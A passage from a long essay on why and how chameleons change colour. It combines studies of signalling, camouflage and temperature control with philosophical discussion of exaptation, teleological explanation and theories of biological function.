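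The r² values for contrast with the vegetation also leave out one of the 20 differences, the one between the Stellenbosch and Vogelgat populations of the Cape dwarf chameleon. These populations are very closely related but differ greatly in habitat and display colour. A single extreme point can dominate a small data set, so removing it is reasonable, but this point is also a real example of the rapid divergence in displays that the study was about.

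The overlap between measures doesn't affect the lack of a link with backgrounds, but measuring colour change during contests could have hidden such a link. A lineage could be very good at matching different leaves without showing it in a fight. With only 21 lineages, the researchers could also have missed a weak relationship. They say a more direct test would use data on the risk of predation in each habitat, including from snakes.

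Dwarf chameleons do sometimes hide by changing colour, as Stuart-Fox and Moussalli clearly say, and Major et al. found background matching in flap-necked chameleons too. The comparison concerns why some lineages change colour so much more than others.

### The chameleons of Oahu

Comparisons between species show the results of selection that happened long ago, but an accident in Hawaii let researchers see what happened after one source of selection, predation, had largely gone. In 1972 a shipment of Jackson's chameleons, probably 36 or fewer, arrived on Oahu from Kenya for the pet trade. They were in poor condition, so somebody left them outdoors to recover, and they wandered off and bred. In Kenya many birds and snakes eat these chameleons, but Oahu has no snakes and no birds of prey that hunt lizards. The main threat there is cats, which see colour poorly.

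Bright colours are less dangerous on Oahu, where chameleons have fewer predators, so males there should have become more conspicuous. Whiting, Holland and colleagues (*Invasive chameleons released from predation display more conspicuous colors*, 2022) compared them with males from the region of Kenya where the shipment probably originated. They showed each male another male, a female, a stuffed hawk and a painted model snake, although they did not get every measurement from every animal. The contest data cover 34 males from Hawaii and 35 from Kenya.

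The Hawaiian males' displays did stand out more in brightness, but not in hue. The Hawaiian males were also less well camouflaged when facing the hawk or the snake. They contrasted more with the vegetation in brightness as both predators would see it, and in hue as birds would see it. Their hue also changed more between display and camouflage.

These differences appeared quickly, probably faster than the paper implies. It dates the chameleons' introduction to 50 years earlier and estimates that 50 to 65 generations had passed. But the researchers measured the animals in 2006, only 34 years after the shipment, which is roughly 34 to 45 generations at 9 to 12 months each. In the simple formula, a variant that starts at 10 per cent with a 5 per cent advantage would reach 37 to 50 per cent in that time. Evolution could therefore have produced a noticeable difference, provided the founders carried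 the right inherited variation.

It is less certain whether the difference between the two populations evolved. The same animal may develop or behave differently in different surroundings, which biologists call plasticity, and a chameleon that grows up without predators might become bolder without any inherited change. To separate plasticity from inherited change, researchers would usually raise young from both populations in the same conditions. Whiting and colleagues didn't do this, and they think both probably contribute to the difference.

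The founders might also have been unusually bright by chance. Whiting and colleagues consider this unlikely because the differences all went in the direction they had predicted. That argument would be stronger if the differences were independent. If the founders happened to be brighter in general, their descendants might stand out more both in contests and in front of predators, and one accident would explain several successful predictions. The study also includes only one introduced population, so the result can't be checked against another.

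Whiting and colleagues argue that the chameleons had adapted to Hawaii. Their evidence is that Hawaiian displays stood out more against Hawaiian vegetation than against Kenyan vegetation. But they also report that the difference in brightness between the two populations was about the same against both backgrounds. If so, a Kenyan male moved to Hawaii would gain about as much brightness contrast as a Hawaiian male does, even though none of his ancestors had lived there. The comparison is better evidence that predators affect how bright males become than that the males have adapted to Hawaiian vegetation.

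It also complicates the conclusion from the dwarf chameleons. In 2008, Stuart-Fox and Moussalli expected predators to have little effect on brief signals, because a male can hide again as soon as the contest ends. In the Hawaii paper, Stuart-Fox and her co-authors conclude that predators do limit how intense such signals become. Predators may therefore have kept the displays from becoming more vivid, even if signalling explains why they are vivid at all.

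### Lizards that have other ways to be colourful

Agamids are the lizard family most closely related to chameleons, and some of them change colour just as dramatically. In *The extent of rapid colour change in male agamid lizards*, Batabyal, Zambre and colleagues (2023) studied six Indian species to find out whether males change colour more in species whose sexes differ more in colour. Biologists call that difference sexual dichromatism, and often treat it as a sign of sexual selection, which is selection through competition for mates. In chameleons, males change colour most in the species whose sexes differ most.

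The researchers measured the lizards' colours at 20 and 35 degrees Celsius, in front of other lizards, and after handling. Across the six species, the correlation between sexual dichromatism and male colour change was 0.194, which could easily be due to chance. But with only six species, a correlation had to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The study could therefore have missed quite a strong relationship, so it does not show that agamids differ from chameleons in this respect.

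Males of *Sarada darwini*, a small fan-throated lizard, were the most colourful of the six species but changed colour very little. Their blue, black and orange are on a flap of skin under the throat, which they flash at other lizards. Males of *Psammophilus dorsalis*, a rock lizard, rely instead on large, rapid colour changes, turning red and black for females and yellow and orange for rivals. So competition for mates may explain why a male has vivid colours without explaining why his skin changes colour. To explain the change, a biologist also needs to know why fixed colours, or colours on a flap of skin, would have served the lizard's ancestors less well.

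### How colour change began, grew and persisted

"Why did colour change evolve?" can mean how the ability began, how it became so dramatic in some chameleons, or why chameleons have kept it. The comparison of dwarf chameleons addresses the second question. All 21 lineages could already change colour, so the differences between them cannot show what the first colour-changing ancestor used the ability for. The Hawaiian study mainly addresses the third question, because it concerns the forces acting on an ability that Jackson's chameleons already had.

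Stuart-Fox and Moussalli suggest that colour change began modestly, for camouflage or temperature control. Their evidence comes from many agamids and iguanas, and from chameleons on the oldest branches of the family, such as the leaf chameleons of the genus *Brookesia*. These animals can change colour a little, mostly in brightness, and generally do so for those two purposes. The common ancestor may have been like them.

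Stuart-Fox and Moussalli left open whether colour change in chameleons first evolved for heat regulation or for camouflage. *Rapid body colouration changes in Oryzias celebensis as a social signal*, a later study of a fish, presents their suggestion as settled. Its introduction states that colour change in chameleons evolved for camouflage and later became a signal, and does not mention heat.

Charles Darwin used similar reasoning about the skull. The bones in a young mammal's skull have gaps between them, which let the head squeeze through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have these gaps too, though they only have to get out of an egg. Darwin inferred that the gaps came from the way skulls grow, not from selection for easier birth, and that mammals later benefited from them.

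In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) used this example to argue that "adaptation" had two meanings. Some biologists used the word for any feature that helps an organism now, and others only for a feature that selection built for its present use. Gould and Vrba kept "adaptation" for the second meaning and coined "exaptation" for useful features that selection did not build for their present use, including any that had no earlier use.

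They illustrated the idea with a common account of how birds evolved, without claiming it was correct. Feathers first kept the animals warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and the feathered arm later became useful for flight. The black heron also spreads its wings over shallow water to make shade, which helps it see fish. Its wings are an exaptation for shading, because they seem no different from those of related herons that don't fish this way. The habit of spreading them is an adaptation, because selection shaped it for fishing.

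Evolutionary claims like these can be tested. Gould and Vrba wrote that a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers were not adaptations for flight. Since the 1990s, palaeontologists have found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly.

As with the heron, the answer for chameleons depends on which part of the trait we mean. If Stuart-Fox and Moussalli are right about the order of events, the basic ability to lighten and darken is an exaptation for signalling, and the larger changes of hue that evolved later are an adaptation for it.

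Some biologists find the term "exaptation" unhelpful. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, gives the example of penguins, whose flying wings were modified by selection for swimming. Selection always works on structures that already exist, so if a change of use makes something an exaptation, most adaptations contain one. This is a fair criticism of applying the word to whole organs, but a weaker criticism of the distinction between what a trait is useful for today and what it first evolved for.

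### Adaptive stories and how to test them

Three years before the article on exaptation, Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, had criticised what they called the adaptationist programme. In their view, too many biologists divided an organism into separate traits and invented a story about how each one was useful. The spandrels of the title are the triangular spaces between the arches that support the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Resting a dome on rounded arches always creates such spaces, but a visitor who sees the mosaics in them might think the architect put them there to hold the mosaics.

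Gould and Lewontin complained mainly that biologists accepted such stories because they were plausible, and also that when one story failed, biologists tended to replace it with another of the same kind instead of considering drift or the way bodies grow. For example, the popular belief that chameleons evolved to match their backgrounds is plausible, and people repeated it long before anyone tested it.

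The best reply is to derive a prediction that could be false, and then check it. Stuart-Fox and Moussalli did this for camouflage, and the prediction failed. Keren-Rotem, Main and colleagues (2024) tested a different form of it in *Genetic and behavioural factors affecting interpopulation colour pattern variation in two congeneric chameleon species*, studying common chameleons in Spain and Israel and flap-necked chameleons in South Africa. If camouflage explained why populations of the same species have different colour patterns, the patterns should vary with the colours of the local ground and plants. The researchers found little sign of this.

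In the flap-necked chameleons, patterns differed more between populations that were genetically further apart, as one would expect if isolated populations had drifted apart by chance. Patterns also varied with habitat type, so drift may not fully explain the differences. Among male common chameleons, colour also varied with body size. Large males are often bright green and guard females, while small males are brown and patchy like females and try to mate unnoticed. The test of camouflage was rough, because the researchers took the colours of the surroundings from satellite images and averaged the vegetation over squares 300 metres wide, whereas a chameleon has to match the bush it is sitting in.

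The studies give better reasons for doubting that camouflage explains the differences in colour change than for being sure that signalling does. The prediction about backgrounds could easily have failed, and it did. The prediction that colour change would go with conspicuous displays was more likely to succeed whether or not signalling was the cause, because both measures included the dominant colour, so its success is weaker evidence.

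Gould and Lewontin also complained that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists tend to replace it with another. When sexual dichromatism failed to predict colour change in the agamids, Batabyal and colleagues suggested instead that the colours of related species might have diverged to help the lizards recognise their own kind, or to suit different light. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they need their own tests before they count as explanations.

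Even a long series of failed predictions would not refute every form of adaptationism. Explanatory adaptationism, one of the forms described in Godfrey-Smith's *Three kinds of adaptationism*, holds that the apparent design of organisms is the most important thing for biology to explain and that selection is the main explanation. Someone could believe this and also think that drift produced most of the differences between chameleons. Studies of chameleons can show how much selection contributed to a trait, but they can't show which questions in biology matter most.

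### Whether selection explains an individual's traits

The evidence is incomplete, but if selection for signalling did spread the two-layered skin through the panther chameleon's ancestors, that would explain why the population consists of males with this skin. Philosophers disagree about whether it would also explain why a particular male has it.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that selection does not explain why an individual has the traits it has. He compared selection to a school that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admissions test explains why everyone in the classroom can read that well, but not why Sam can. To explain that, we would have to look at how Sam learnt to read. Similarly, selection determines which chameleons survive, but each survivor has its skin because of the genes it inherited and the way it developed.

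Karen Neander replied in the 1990s that selection does more than sort, because its effects accumulate. Suppose colour change requires two inherited changes in the skin, and the second arises by mutation in one birth in a million. If one chameleon in a thousand has the first change, one birth in a billion will combine them. If selection has already spread the first change to every chameleon, one birth in a million will, which makes the combination a thousand times more likely. The classroom is different because admitting good readers doesn't produce new children who read even better.

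Sober could accept Neander's arithmetic, because his claim is narrower. According to Helgeson's *What selection can and cannot explain* (2013), Sober denied that selection explains why a given individual has its traits rather than different ones. Neander's calculation explains why a chameleon with both changes exists, when otherwise only chameleons without them would have, but it doesn't explain why that same chameleon has the changes rather than lacking them. Helgeson argues that a more recent critic, Bence Nanay, also missed this contrast and so didn't address Sober's claim.

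The narrow contrast raises the question of whether this male could have had different parents, which biologists don't usually need to answer. Many philosophers think that an individual could not have come from a different egg and sperm, a view called origin essentialism. If they are right, different selection in the past would have put another chameleon on the branch rather than given this male different skin, because he would never have existed.

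Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, finds it odd that the reach of a biological theory should depend on this. He argues that Sober and his defenders use a faulty test of what is relevant to an explanation when they ask whether the individual would still have had the trait if selection had been different.

But Birch also rejects one quick argument for the opposite view, that because past selection for a trait helps to explain why an individual exists, it also helps to explain why he has that trait. By that reasoning, if having an appendix helped my ancestors to survive, their appendixes would help to explain why I have an opposable thumb. To avoid this, someone who thinks selection explains an individual's traits has to connect selection for a particular trait with that same trait in the individual. For the chameleon, the connection would be that selection for better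 displays kept certain genes in his family line, he inherited them, and they built his skin.

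## The teleological explanation: what colour change is for

A teleological explanation of a chameleon's colour change names the end that the change serves. A chameleon that darkens may be giving in to a rival, hiding from a bird or warming itself in the sun. Knowing how selection shaped its skin is not enough to tell which of these it is doing. Researchers find out by altering the animal's circumstances and seeing how its colour responds, or by altering its colour and seeing what follows.

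### What "in order to" adds

A teleological explanation has the form "the animal does A in order to bring about G". This claims more than "A brings about G". When a male panther chameleon turns yellow in front of a rival, he may drive the rival off, but he also becomes easier for hawks to spot. It would be odd to say that he turns yellow in order to be spotted by hawks, even though turning yellow has that effect.

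In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed an analysis that captures the difference. An animal does A in order to bring about G if A tends to bring about G and the animal does A *because* of that tendency. One way to check the second condition is to ask whether the animal would still do A without the tendency. If yellow skin had never had any effect on rivals, males would probably not turn yellow when they meet one. But they would still display if hawks had never been able to see yellow, perhaps more conspicuously, as the chameleons of Oahu do.

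Only the activities of an animal or its parts can have a goal in this sense. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Similarly, a chameleon's change of colour might have a goal, but its layer of iridophores does not.

### How an end can explain what comes before it

The old objection to teleological explanations is that they put the cause after the effect. The rival retreats after the male turns yellow, so the retreat can't have caused the colour change. Sometimes the rival doesn't retreat at all, and then there is no later event that could be the cause.

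The teleological explanation relies on the tendency of yellow skin to drive rivals away, not on this rival's retreat. The tendency exists before the male changes colour, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and it exists even if this rival stands his ground.

The tendency must still affect what the male does in some way. In people, this often happens through an intention. Someone who salts an icy path has in mind what salt does to ice before salting it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that intention can't be the general answer, because a tadpole develops into a frog without wanting to. Mayr's answer was the program in the animal's genes and nervous system, which exists before the behaviour begins and which learning can modify in many animals. Okasha considers the idea of a genetic program questionable, but the reply to the objection doesn't depend on it. The reply requires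 only something already present in the male, inherited or learnt, that he has because of what yellow skin tends to do to rivals.

### The behavioural marks of a goal

Nobody can observe a chameleon's goals directly, so biologists and philosophers have looked for signs of them in behaviour. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made an influential attempt in *Behavior, Purpose, and Teleology* (1943), which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They proposed that negative feedback can explain teleological behaviour (Nahas, *Organisms as Agents*, 2025). A system with negative feedback detects how far it is from some state and acts to reduce the gap, as a thermostat does when it switches on the heating in a cold room.

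Okasha summarises two marks of goal-directed behaviour that Nagel described. A system shows *plasticity* if it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. It shows *persistence* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise divert it from that end. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent whether a person has just drunk a litre of water or spent an hour sweating.

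But a marble in a bowl has both marks too. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if nudged. Few people would say that it rolls in order to reach the bottom, so Nagel added a further requirement, "orthogonality", which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently, so that only the organisation of the system makes the correction offset the disturbance. When a marble is off-centre, gravity and the slope of the bowl are enough to bring it back. Nothing comparable forces a chameleon on a dark branch to turn dark, and one with a damaged nerve might stay pale.

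A search for something that isn't there raises a different problem. If goal-directed behaviour is steered by signals from the goal, a person searching a house for keys that fell down a drain has no goal, because there are no keys in the house to send signals. Yet the person is clearly searching in order to find them. The same problem can arise with chameleons. Ligon (2015), in *Chameleon Color Change Communicates Conquest and Capitulation*, put male veiled chameleons in front of a robotic chameleon, and some of them brightened and displayed at it, although there was no rival to send signals. To explain such cases, we have to refer to something in the animal, such as its response to the shape and movements of a male, and to what displays usually achieve.

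These problems matter most to someone who wants to *define* goal-directed behaviour by its outward marks. Okasha distinguishes what makes a process goal-directed from how people can tell that it is. Plasticity and persistence can be good evidence of a goal even if they are not what having a goal consists of. Nahas argues that goal-directedness requires an agent to whom the goal belongs. On this view, a thermostat's target temperature is really the householder's goal. A chameleon that avoids a predator has its own interest in the outcome, so it is much easier to attribute the goal to the chameleon itself.

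Even when behaviour clearly has a goal, it may be hard to say which one. Tiny freshwater animals in the plankton move up and down every day as the light changes. Wright noted that an experimenter can use artificial lamps to show that they keep the brightness around them roughly constant. But steady light itself probably does not benefit them. Okasha thinks the likely benefit is avoiding predators, for which light is a convenient guide. Similarly, a chameleon's skin may respond to light or warmth while the benefit of changing colour is something else.

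### Signalling to rivals

The evidence for signalling is most detailed in male veiled chameleons, from south-western Arabia. Ligon and Kevin McGraw staged 45 contests among ten males, pairing each male with every other once. Science News' *Before a fight, chameleons engage in colorful communication* reports that they tracked colour and brightness at 28 spots on each animal, and that in 17 of the contests both males changed colour rapidly and behaved aggressively. The summary in *Data from: Chameleons communicate with complex colour changes during contests* (2014) reports that males whose stripes became brighter were more likely to approach their opponent. Head brightness was a better guide to fighting ability. National Geographic's *Chameleons convey different info with different body parts* notes that this makes sense because the males face each other head-on when they fight.

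These correlations don't by themselves show that males brighten in order to influence a rival. A strong, excited male might turn bright as a side effect of his excitement, while his rival reacts only to his size and movements. The teleological claim requires evidence that a male's colour affects what his rival does.

Ligon anaesthetised 27 male chameleons and covered them in opaque paint that followed each animal's own pattern, once in the bright colours of an aggressive male and once in the dark colours of a submissive one. He matched the paints to skin colours as chameleons see them, and all but the dark green should have been indistinguishable from real skin. Each male then faced an unpainted stranger of about his own size once in each set of colours. Ligon analysed the 27 of 54 contests that had a clear winner and loser.

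Whether a painted male's colour matched his behaviour seemed to affect how much aggression he received, while colour alone made no clear difference. Opponents were more likely to approach and attack a dark male that advanced, or a bright male that held back, than a male whose colour and behaviour matched. So dark skin seems to protect a male only if he also behaves submissively. This agrees with another of Ligon's studies, in which winners were less aggressive towards losers that darkened quickly.

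The result is not secure. The effect of the mismatch on total aggression disappeared when Ligon left out the most aggressive contest, in which the painted male was dark and advancing. One extreme score matters less for the likelihood of an approach or attack, because each contest then counts only as a yes or a no. But 27 contests are few to divide among four combinations of colour and behaviour. Ligon also controlled only the males' colour, not whether they advanced, so the males that advanced may have differed in other ways that their opponents noticed. Ligon and McGraw (2016), in *Data from: Social costs enforce honesty of a dynamic signal of motivation*, nevertheless conclude that attacks on mismatched males help to keep the signal honest.

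Rivals would have little reason to heed a signal that any male could fake. The robotic chameleon helped in studying whether brightening is an honest signal, because it gave every male the same opponent. Males whose stripes reached full brightness sooner tended to have a stronger bite. A rival that retreats from a male that brightens quickly may therefore be avoiding a painful fight, which would explain why brightening tends to deter rivals.

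Together, the experiments support the claims that male veiled chameleons brighten to threaten rivals and that losing males darken to avoid further attack. These claims concern what the colours do in living animals, whereas the comparison of 21 dwarf chameleon lineages was about how colour change evolved.

### Hiding against a background

If a chameleon changes colour to match its background, changing the background should change its colour, even with no predator in sight. Major et al. tested this with flap-necked chameleons in a study published in August 2025. They put each animal in a box with grey walls, floor and perch for 20 minutes, to remove any effect of its home cage, and then moved it to a box lined with printed paper. The paper was yellow, orange, yellow-green, blue-green, black, white, grey or patterned. A camera behind a small trapdoor photographed the animal's side repeatedly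 over 21 minutes.

The researchers then calculated how the skin and paper would look to a peafowl, the closest available model for the eyes of shrikes, which prey on chameleons. They expressed differences in hue as "just noticeable differences", where a value below one means the bird could not tell the chameleon's colour from the background. The calculation left out ultraviolet light, which many birds can see, partly because paper that reflects it is hard to print.

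| Background | What happened over time |
|---|---|
| Yellow | Hue moved closer to the background |
| Orange | Hue moved closer to the background |
| Yellow-green and blue-green | No clear change, but already a close match |
| Black | Skin darkened by 23.3% on average |
| White | Skin lightened by 20.7% on average, but this could be chance |
| Patterned | No sign of matching the size of the patches |

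The improvement on yellow was modest. At the fitted rate of 0.052 per minute, it was about one just noticeable difference over a 21-minute trial. The article doesn't include the number of chameleons tested, so it is hard to judge how far the results might apply to other flap-necked chameleons.

The evidence for matching brightness is stronger than the evidence for matching hue. The chameleons darkened significantly more on black than on grey or white, so darkening was not just a reaction to a new box. Such a reaction is harder to rule out for hue. If chameleons turned a little yellower whenever someone moved them, they would have come closer to both the yellow and the orange paper. The rate of change differed across the four hues overall, but no single pair differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But a general drift towards yellow would probably have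 worsened the match with blue-green, which stayed about the same.

The experiment also tests only part of what Nagel meant by plasticity. The animals became darker or yellower depending on where they were, as they should if the goal is to resemble the surroundings, but they all started from grey. A fuller test would start some chameleons on black and others on white, move them all to the same grey box, and check whether they end up the same shade. Changing the paper again once an animal had settled would test for persistence.

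Other experiments add a predator. In *Camouflage and colour change*, Stuart-Fox, Whiting and Moussalli compared how several populations of one dwarf chameleon species responded to model birds and snakes. In *Predator-specific camouflage in chameleons*, Stuart-Fox, Moussalli and Whiting (2008) then found that another species changes colour differently for the two predators. McGowen and Robin report that the chameleons matched their background more closely in both hue and brightness when they faced a bird. Birds could still see them more easily than snakes could, because snakes are worse at telling colours apart.

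This helps to distinguish two possible purposes of colour change. If the purpose were to match the background as closely as possible, dwarf chameleons should have matched it equally well in front of both predators. If the purpose is to avoid detection by whichever predator is present, a rougher match is enough for a snake. The results fit the second purpose better, although the chameleons might also have found the model snake less alarming than the model bird.

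### Warming up and cooling down

Since a dark chameleon warms up faster in the sun, a cold one might darken in order to get warm. Major et al. list temperature control, signalling and camouflage as the three uses of colour change, and cite a 1993 study by Walton and Bennett that linked colour to temperature in Kenyan chameleons.

The flap-necked chameleons that darken only on the side facing the morning sun fit this explanation well, because darkening the shaded side would bring in hardly any extra heat. But their skin may simply be responding to light. To find out, an experimenter could shine the same light on cold and warm chameleons. If they darken to warm up, the cold ones should darken more, and they should turn paler once they have warmed up, even under the same light.

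It would also help to compare cold chameleons in sunlight with equally cold ones in the dark, where dark skin brings no benefit. If they darken in both, their skin is responding to cold itself, and the animals don't check whether there is any sun to absorb. Warming could still be the purpose of darkening, because cold may be a good enough guide to when it helps, just as light is a good enough guide for the plankton.

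The size of the effect matters too, because a colour change can alter an animal's temperature without being for temperature control. Suppose a chameleon's skin reflects 20 per cent of visible light and then darkens by 23 per cent, as the flap-necked chameleons did on black. It now reflects about 15 per cent and absorbs about 85 per cent, up from 80. It therefore absorbs only 6 per cent more visible light than before, and the increase is smaller for sunlight as a whole if the skin reflects as much near-infrared light as before. Darkening that helps a chameleon hide may therefore do little to warm it. A good case for temperature control needs measurements of both the colour change and the heat gained from it.

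### Why colour change has no single purpose

The same change can serve different ends, and the end often depends on the situation:

| Situation | Change | Likely end |
|---|---|---|
| Veiled male challenging a rival | Brightens | Threatening the rival |
| Veiled male losing a contest | Darkens | Avoiding further attack |
| Flap-necked chameleon on a black background | Darkens | Hiding |
| Flap-necked chameleon in the morning sun | Darkens on the sunny side | Warming up |

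Someone who saw only the darkening could not tell which purpose it served. Results from one species also can't be assumed to hold for all the others. The painted males were veiled chameleons, the chameleons tested against printed backgrounds were flap-necked chameleons, and the bird and snake trials used dwarf chameleons. In their introduction to the agamid study, Batabyal and colleagues note that few species have had their colour change measured across many different contexts.

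The ends can also conflict. A veiled male that meets a rival on a cold, sunny morning would warm up faster if he were dark, but he has to be bright to threaten the rival. In common chameleons, courtship can conflict with hiding, and males resolve this differently. Major et al. describe a 2016 study in which small males that mate by stealth were quicker to switch to courtship colours, and less likely to hide when a female was present. Larger males tended to take on the colour of the background. An explanation that mentioned only camouflage or only signalling would leave out the choice between them.

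Different parts of the body can serve different purposes at the same time. Keren-Rotem and colleagues report that biologists generally think the colours on a lizard's back camouflage it from birds overhead, while those on its sides and belly are social signals. A chameleon could therefore threaten a rival with the colours on its flank while its back stays inconspicuous. This reduces the conflict between signalling and camouflage but doesn't remove it, because a bird can also attack from the side.

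The question "What is colour change for?" can be answered only for a particular species, situation and part of the body. For example, the claim that a losing male veiled chameleon darkens in order to avoid further attack is specific enough to test. The claim that chameleons change colour for camouflage is too general to test, because it could be true of a dwarf chameleon facing a hawk and false of the same animal when it meets a rival.

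### What an end predicts

A list of the colours a chameleon has shown in the past helps predict what it will do in the same circumstances, but is little help in new ones. From "darker on black, yellower on yellow", we can't infer what a flap-necked chameleon would do on brown, a background that Major et al. did not test but recommend for future work. If the animal changes colour in order to match its background, it should turn brown there, as long as its skin can produce the colour.

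Knowing what colour change is for also lets us predict when an animal should not change. Camouflage works among leaves but not on bare ground with nothing to blend into. Drown, Liebl and Anderson (2022), in *The functional basis for variable antipredatory behavioral strategies in the chameleon*, found that veiled chameleons almost never tried to hide from a predator in an open habitat. In a closed habitat, the individuals best able to change colour, as a bird would see it, were the most likely to hide. A list of the colours the animals had shown among leaves would not have predicted this difference between habitats.

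An animal that can't achieve an end by one means may use another. Rock gobies, small fish that live in tidal pools, can match only certain colours, and Major et al. describe how they compensate by choosing surfaces they can match. A chameleon that can't match its perch might likewise move to a better one. We could predict that move from a record of its colours only if we knew what the colours were for.

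However, we cannot infer what the skin can do from the purpose of colour change alone. Common chameleons turned green or brown on artificial bushes of those colours but did not match off-white, yellow or blue ones, although doing so would have made them harder to see. We need to know the mechanism to predict such failures.

People who favour one purpose for colour change can also easily explain away results that count against it. When a chameleon fails to match its background, someone who thinks colour change is for camouflage can reply that changing colour takes too much energy, or that the animal had something more urgent to do. Either may be true, but each needs its own evidence. Major et al. suggest that their chameleons may have failed to match the patterned paper because pattern changes take longer than 21 minutes. Leaving the animals with the paper for several hours would test that.

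## What makes something a purpose: theories of biological function

When a male veiled chameleon brightens at a rival, he threatens the rival, but he also uses energy, becomes easier for birds to see and may attract a photographer. Most biologists would call the threat the function of the brightening and the rest side effects. Ligon's painted chameleons are evidence that colour affects rivals, but they can't show what makes that effect the function, because attracting a photographer is also a real effect.

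Function can't simply mean usefulness. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, points out that adrenaline speeds up metabolism, which helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but that this is not what adrenaline is for. Conversely, some salmon die because their sex organs do what they are for. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, recalls that smoking once saved Bertrand Russell's life, because he was in the smoking section of a plane that crashed and killed the passengers in the other section. Similarly, if a photographer's pictures of bright chameleons persuaded a government to protect their forest, the chameleons would benefit from their bright skin, but attracting photographers would still not be its function.

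A theory of function has to distinguish a trait's functions from effects that are beneficial only by luck. Ideally it should also allow a trait to have a function it fails to perform, since a heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood.

### Wright: being there because of an effect

In 1973, Larry Wright published an account of functions similar to his analysis of "in order to" in the previous section. He proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Chameleons plausibly have colour-changing skin because it hides them or impresses rivals. The skin also uses energy and attracts photographers, but these effects don't explain why chameleons have it. The same test works for tools, since a can opener is in the drawer because it opens cans. Godfrey-Smith (1993) wrote in *Functions* that Wright's article had decisively changed the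 debate and that much of the later work refined his idea.

Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a scientist whose apparatus has a leaking hose. The escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a result of the leak, but releasing gas is not the leak's function.

Wright's "because" is also unclear. A newly hatched chameleon has its skin before the skin has hidden it from anything, so hiding that chameleon can't be what produced the skin. The natural solution is to say that the chameleon has its skin because similar skin hid its ancestors. But Wright denied that "because it does Z" means "because things like it did Z in the past", and Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) complains that Wright never explained what else it could mean.

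### Selected effects

Millikan's theory defines a thing's function by its history. Roughly, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, and it exists partly because they did. Karen Neander defines function in physiology similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, her definition is that a part's function is to do what earlier parts of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce and so caused selection to favour the genes for that part. Philosophers call these selected-effects theories.

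The leak in the hose has no function on this view, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan adds that the trait must have spread or survived in competition with alternatives. Otherwise every stage of a repeating cycle would have a function, because each stage helps cause its own recurrence.

On this theory, a male's display is for signalling if males with better displays left more offspring because of how other chameleons responded. Using energy is not a function of the display, because it did not help males reproduce, and neither is attracting photographers, because the display evolved before there were any. A claim about function is therefore a claim about the past, so experiments on living males support it only indirectly, as evidence of what similar displays may have done for their ancestors.

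It also raises the question of how far back to look. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but flippers are not for flying. In the 1990s Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths proposed that only recent selection counts. Selection can continue after a trait has spread to every member of a species, because it keeps removing harmful mutations. So if colour change began as camouflage but selection has recently maintained it for signalling, its function on this view is now signalling.

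Jackson's chameleons on Oahu, which have had few predators since 1972, show how hard it is to decide what counts as "recent" selection. If the past thousand generations count, their colour change is still for hiding from birds, but if only the past thirty count, it may not be. Millikan sees no point in a precise cut-off, because divisions in nature are seldom sharp. Capraru's worry is more basic. Ostriches have wings partly because their distant ancestors flew, so anyone who ties a thing's function to the reasons it exists has to justify leaving that reason out.

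### The duplicate with no history

Suppose molecules happen to collide on a branch and form an exact copy of a male panther chameleon. The copy turns yellow when a rival appears, and the rival retreats. But the copy has no ancestors, so on a selected-effects theory its yellow skin is not for signalling and its heart is not for pumping blood. Many people find this plainly wrong, since every part of the copy works as well as the original's.

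Millikan raised this objection herself, using an imaginary double of her reader. She replies that the double's heart is like fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She means her definition to explain what functions are, as chemists explain that water is H₂O, and not to describe how people use the word. William Harvey could discover what the heart is for without knowing about natural selection, just as people could recognise water before chemistry existed. In the real world, nothing as intricate as an animal has ever appeared without a history of selection, so intricate, well-organised parts are a reliable sign of function, but they aren't what makes something have a function.

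The reply depends on whether "function" names a single kind of thing. Millikan contrasts it with "jade", which turned out to name two different minerals. She thinks that functions nearly always turn out to have the same kind of history. If she is wrong, the duplicate's heart could have a function in one sense and lack it in another.

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, notes that on any selected-effects theory the first occurrence of a trait normally has no function either. The first chameleon whose crystals moved further apart may have benefited at once, but selection had not yet favoured the change. This conclusion is easier to accept than the one about the duplicate, because a helpful mutation is still an accident.

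### Causal roles

Cummins rejected the idea that a natural object's function explains why it is there. The function of a sundial's pointer does explain why it is there, because somebody put it there to cast a shadow. But suppose a stone from a ruined building fell on to a mosaic, and local people have used it as a sundial pointer for centuries. Its function is now to tell the time, but that doesn't explain why it is there. Hearts and chameleon skin are like the stone, because nobody put them there for a reason.

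He argued that natural selection does not fill the gap. An animal has an organ because its genes specify it, whatever the organ does. Selection can remove a bad genetic plan from the population, but it can't change the plan. Millikan replies that a thing can have more than one cause. If colour change kept an ancestor alive long enough to breed, it is part of the reason why a living descendant exists and has the trait. Their disagreement resembles the dispute between Sober and Neander over whether selection explains an individual's traits.

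For Cummins, functions explain what a system can do. We break a complicated ability down into simpler abilities of the parts and show how these combine. A part's function is what it contributes to the complicated ability. In explaining how a panther chameleon turns yellow, for example, we give the upper iridophores the function of reflecting longer wavelengths when their crystals move apart, and the yellow pigment the function of absorbing violet and blue light. The accidental duplicate's skin has the same functions, because it works in the same way.

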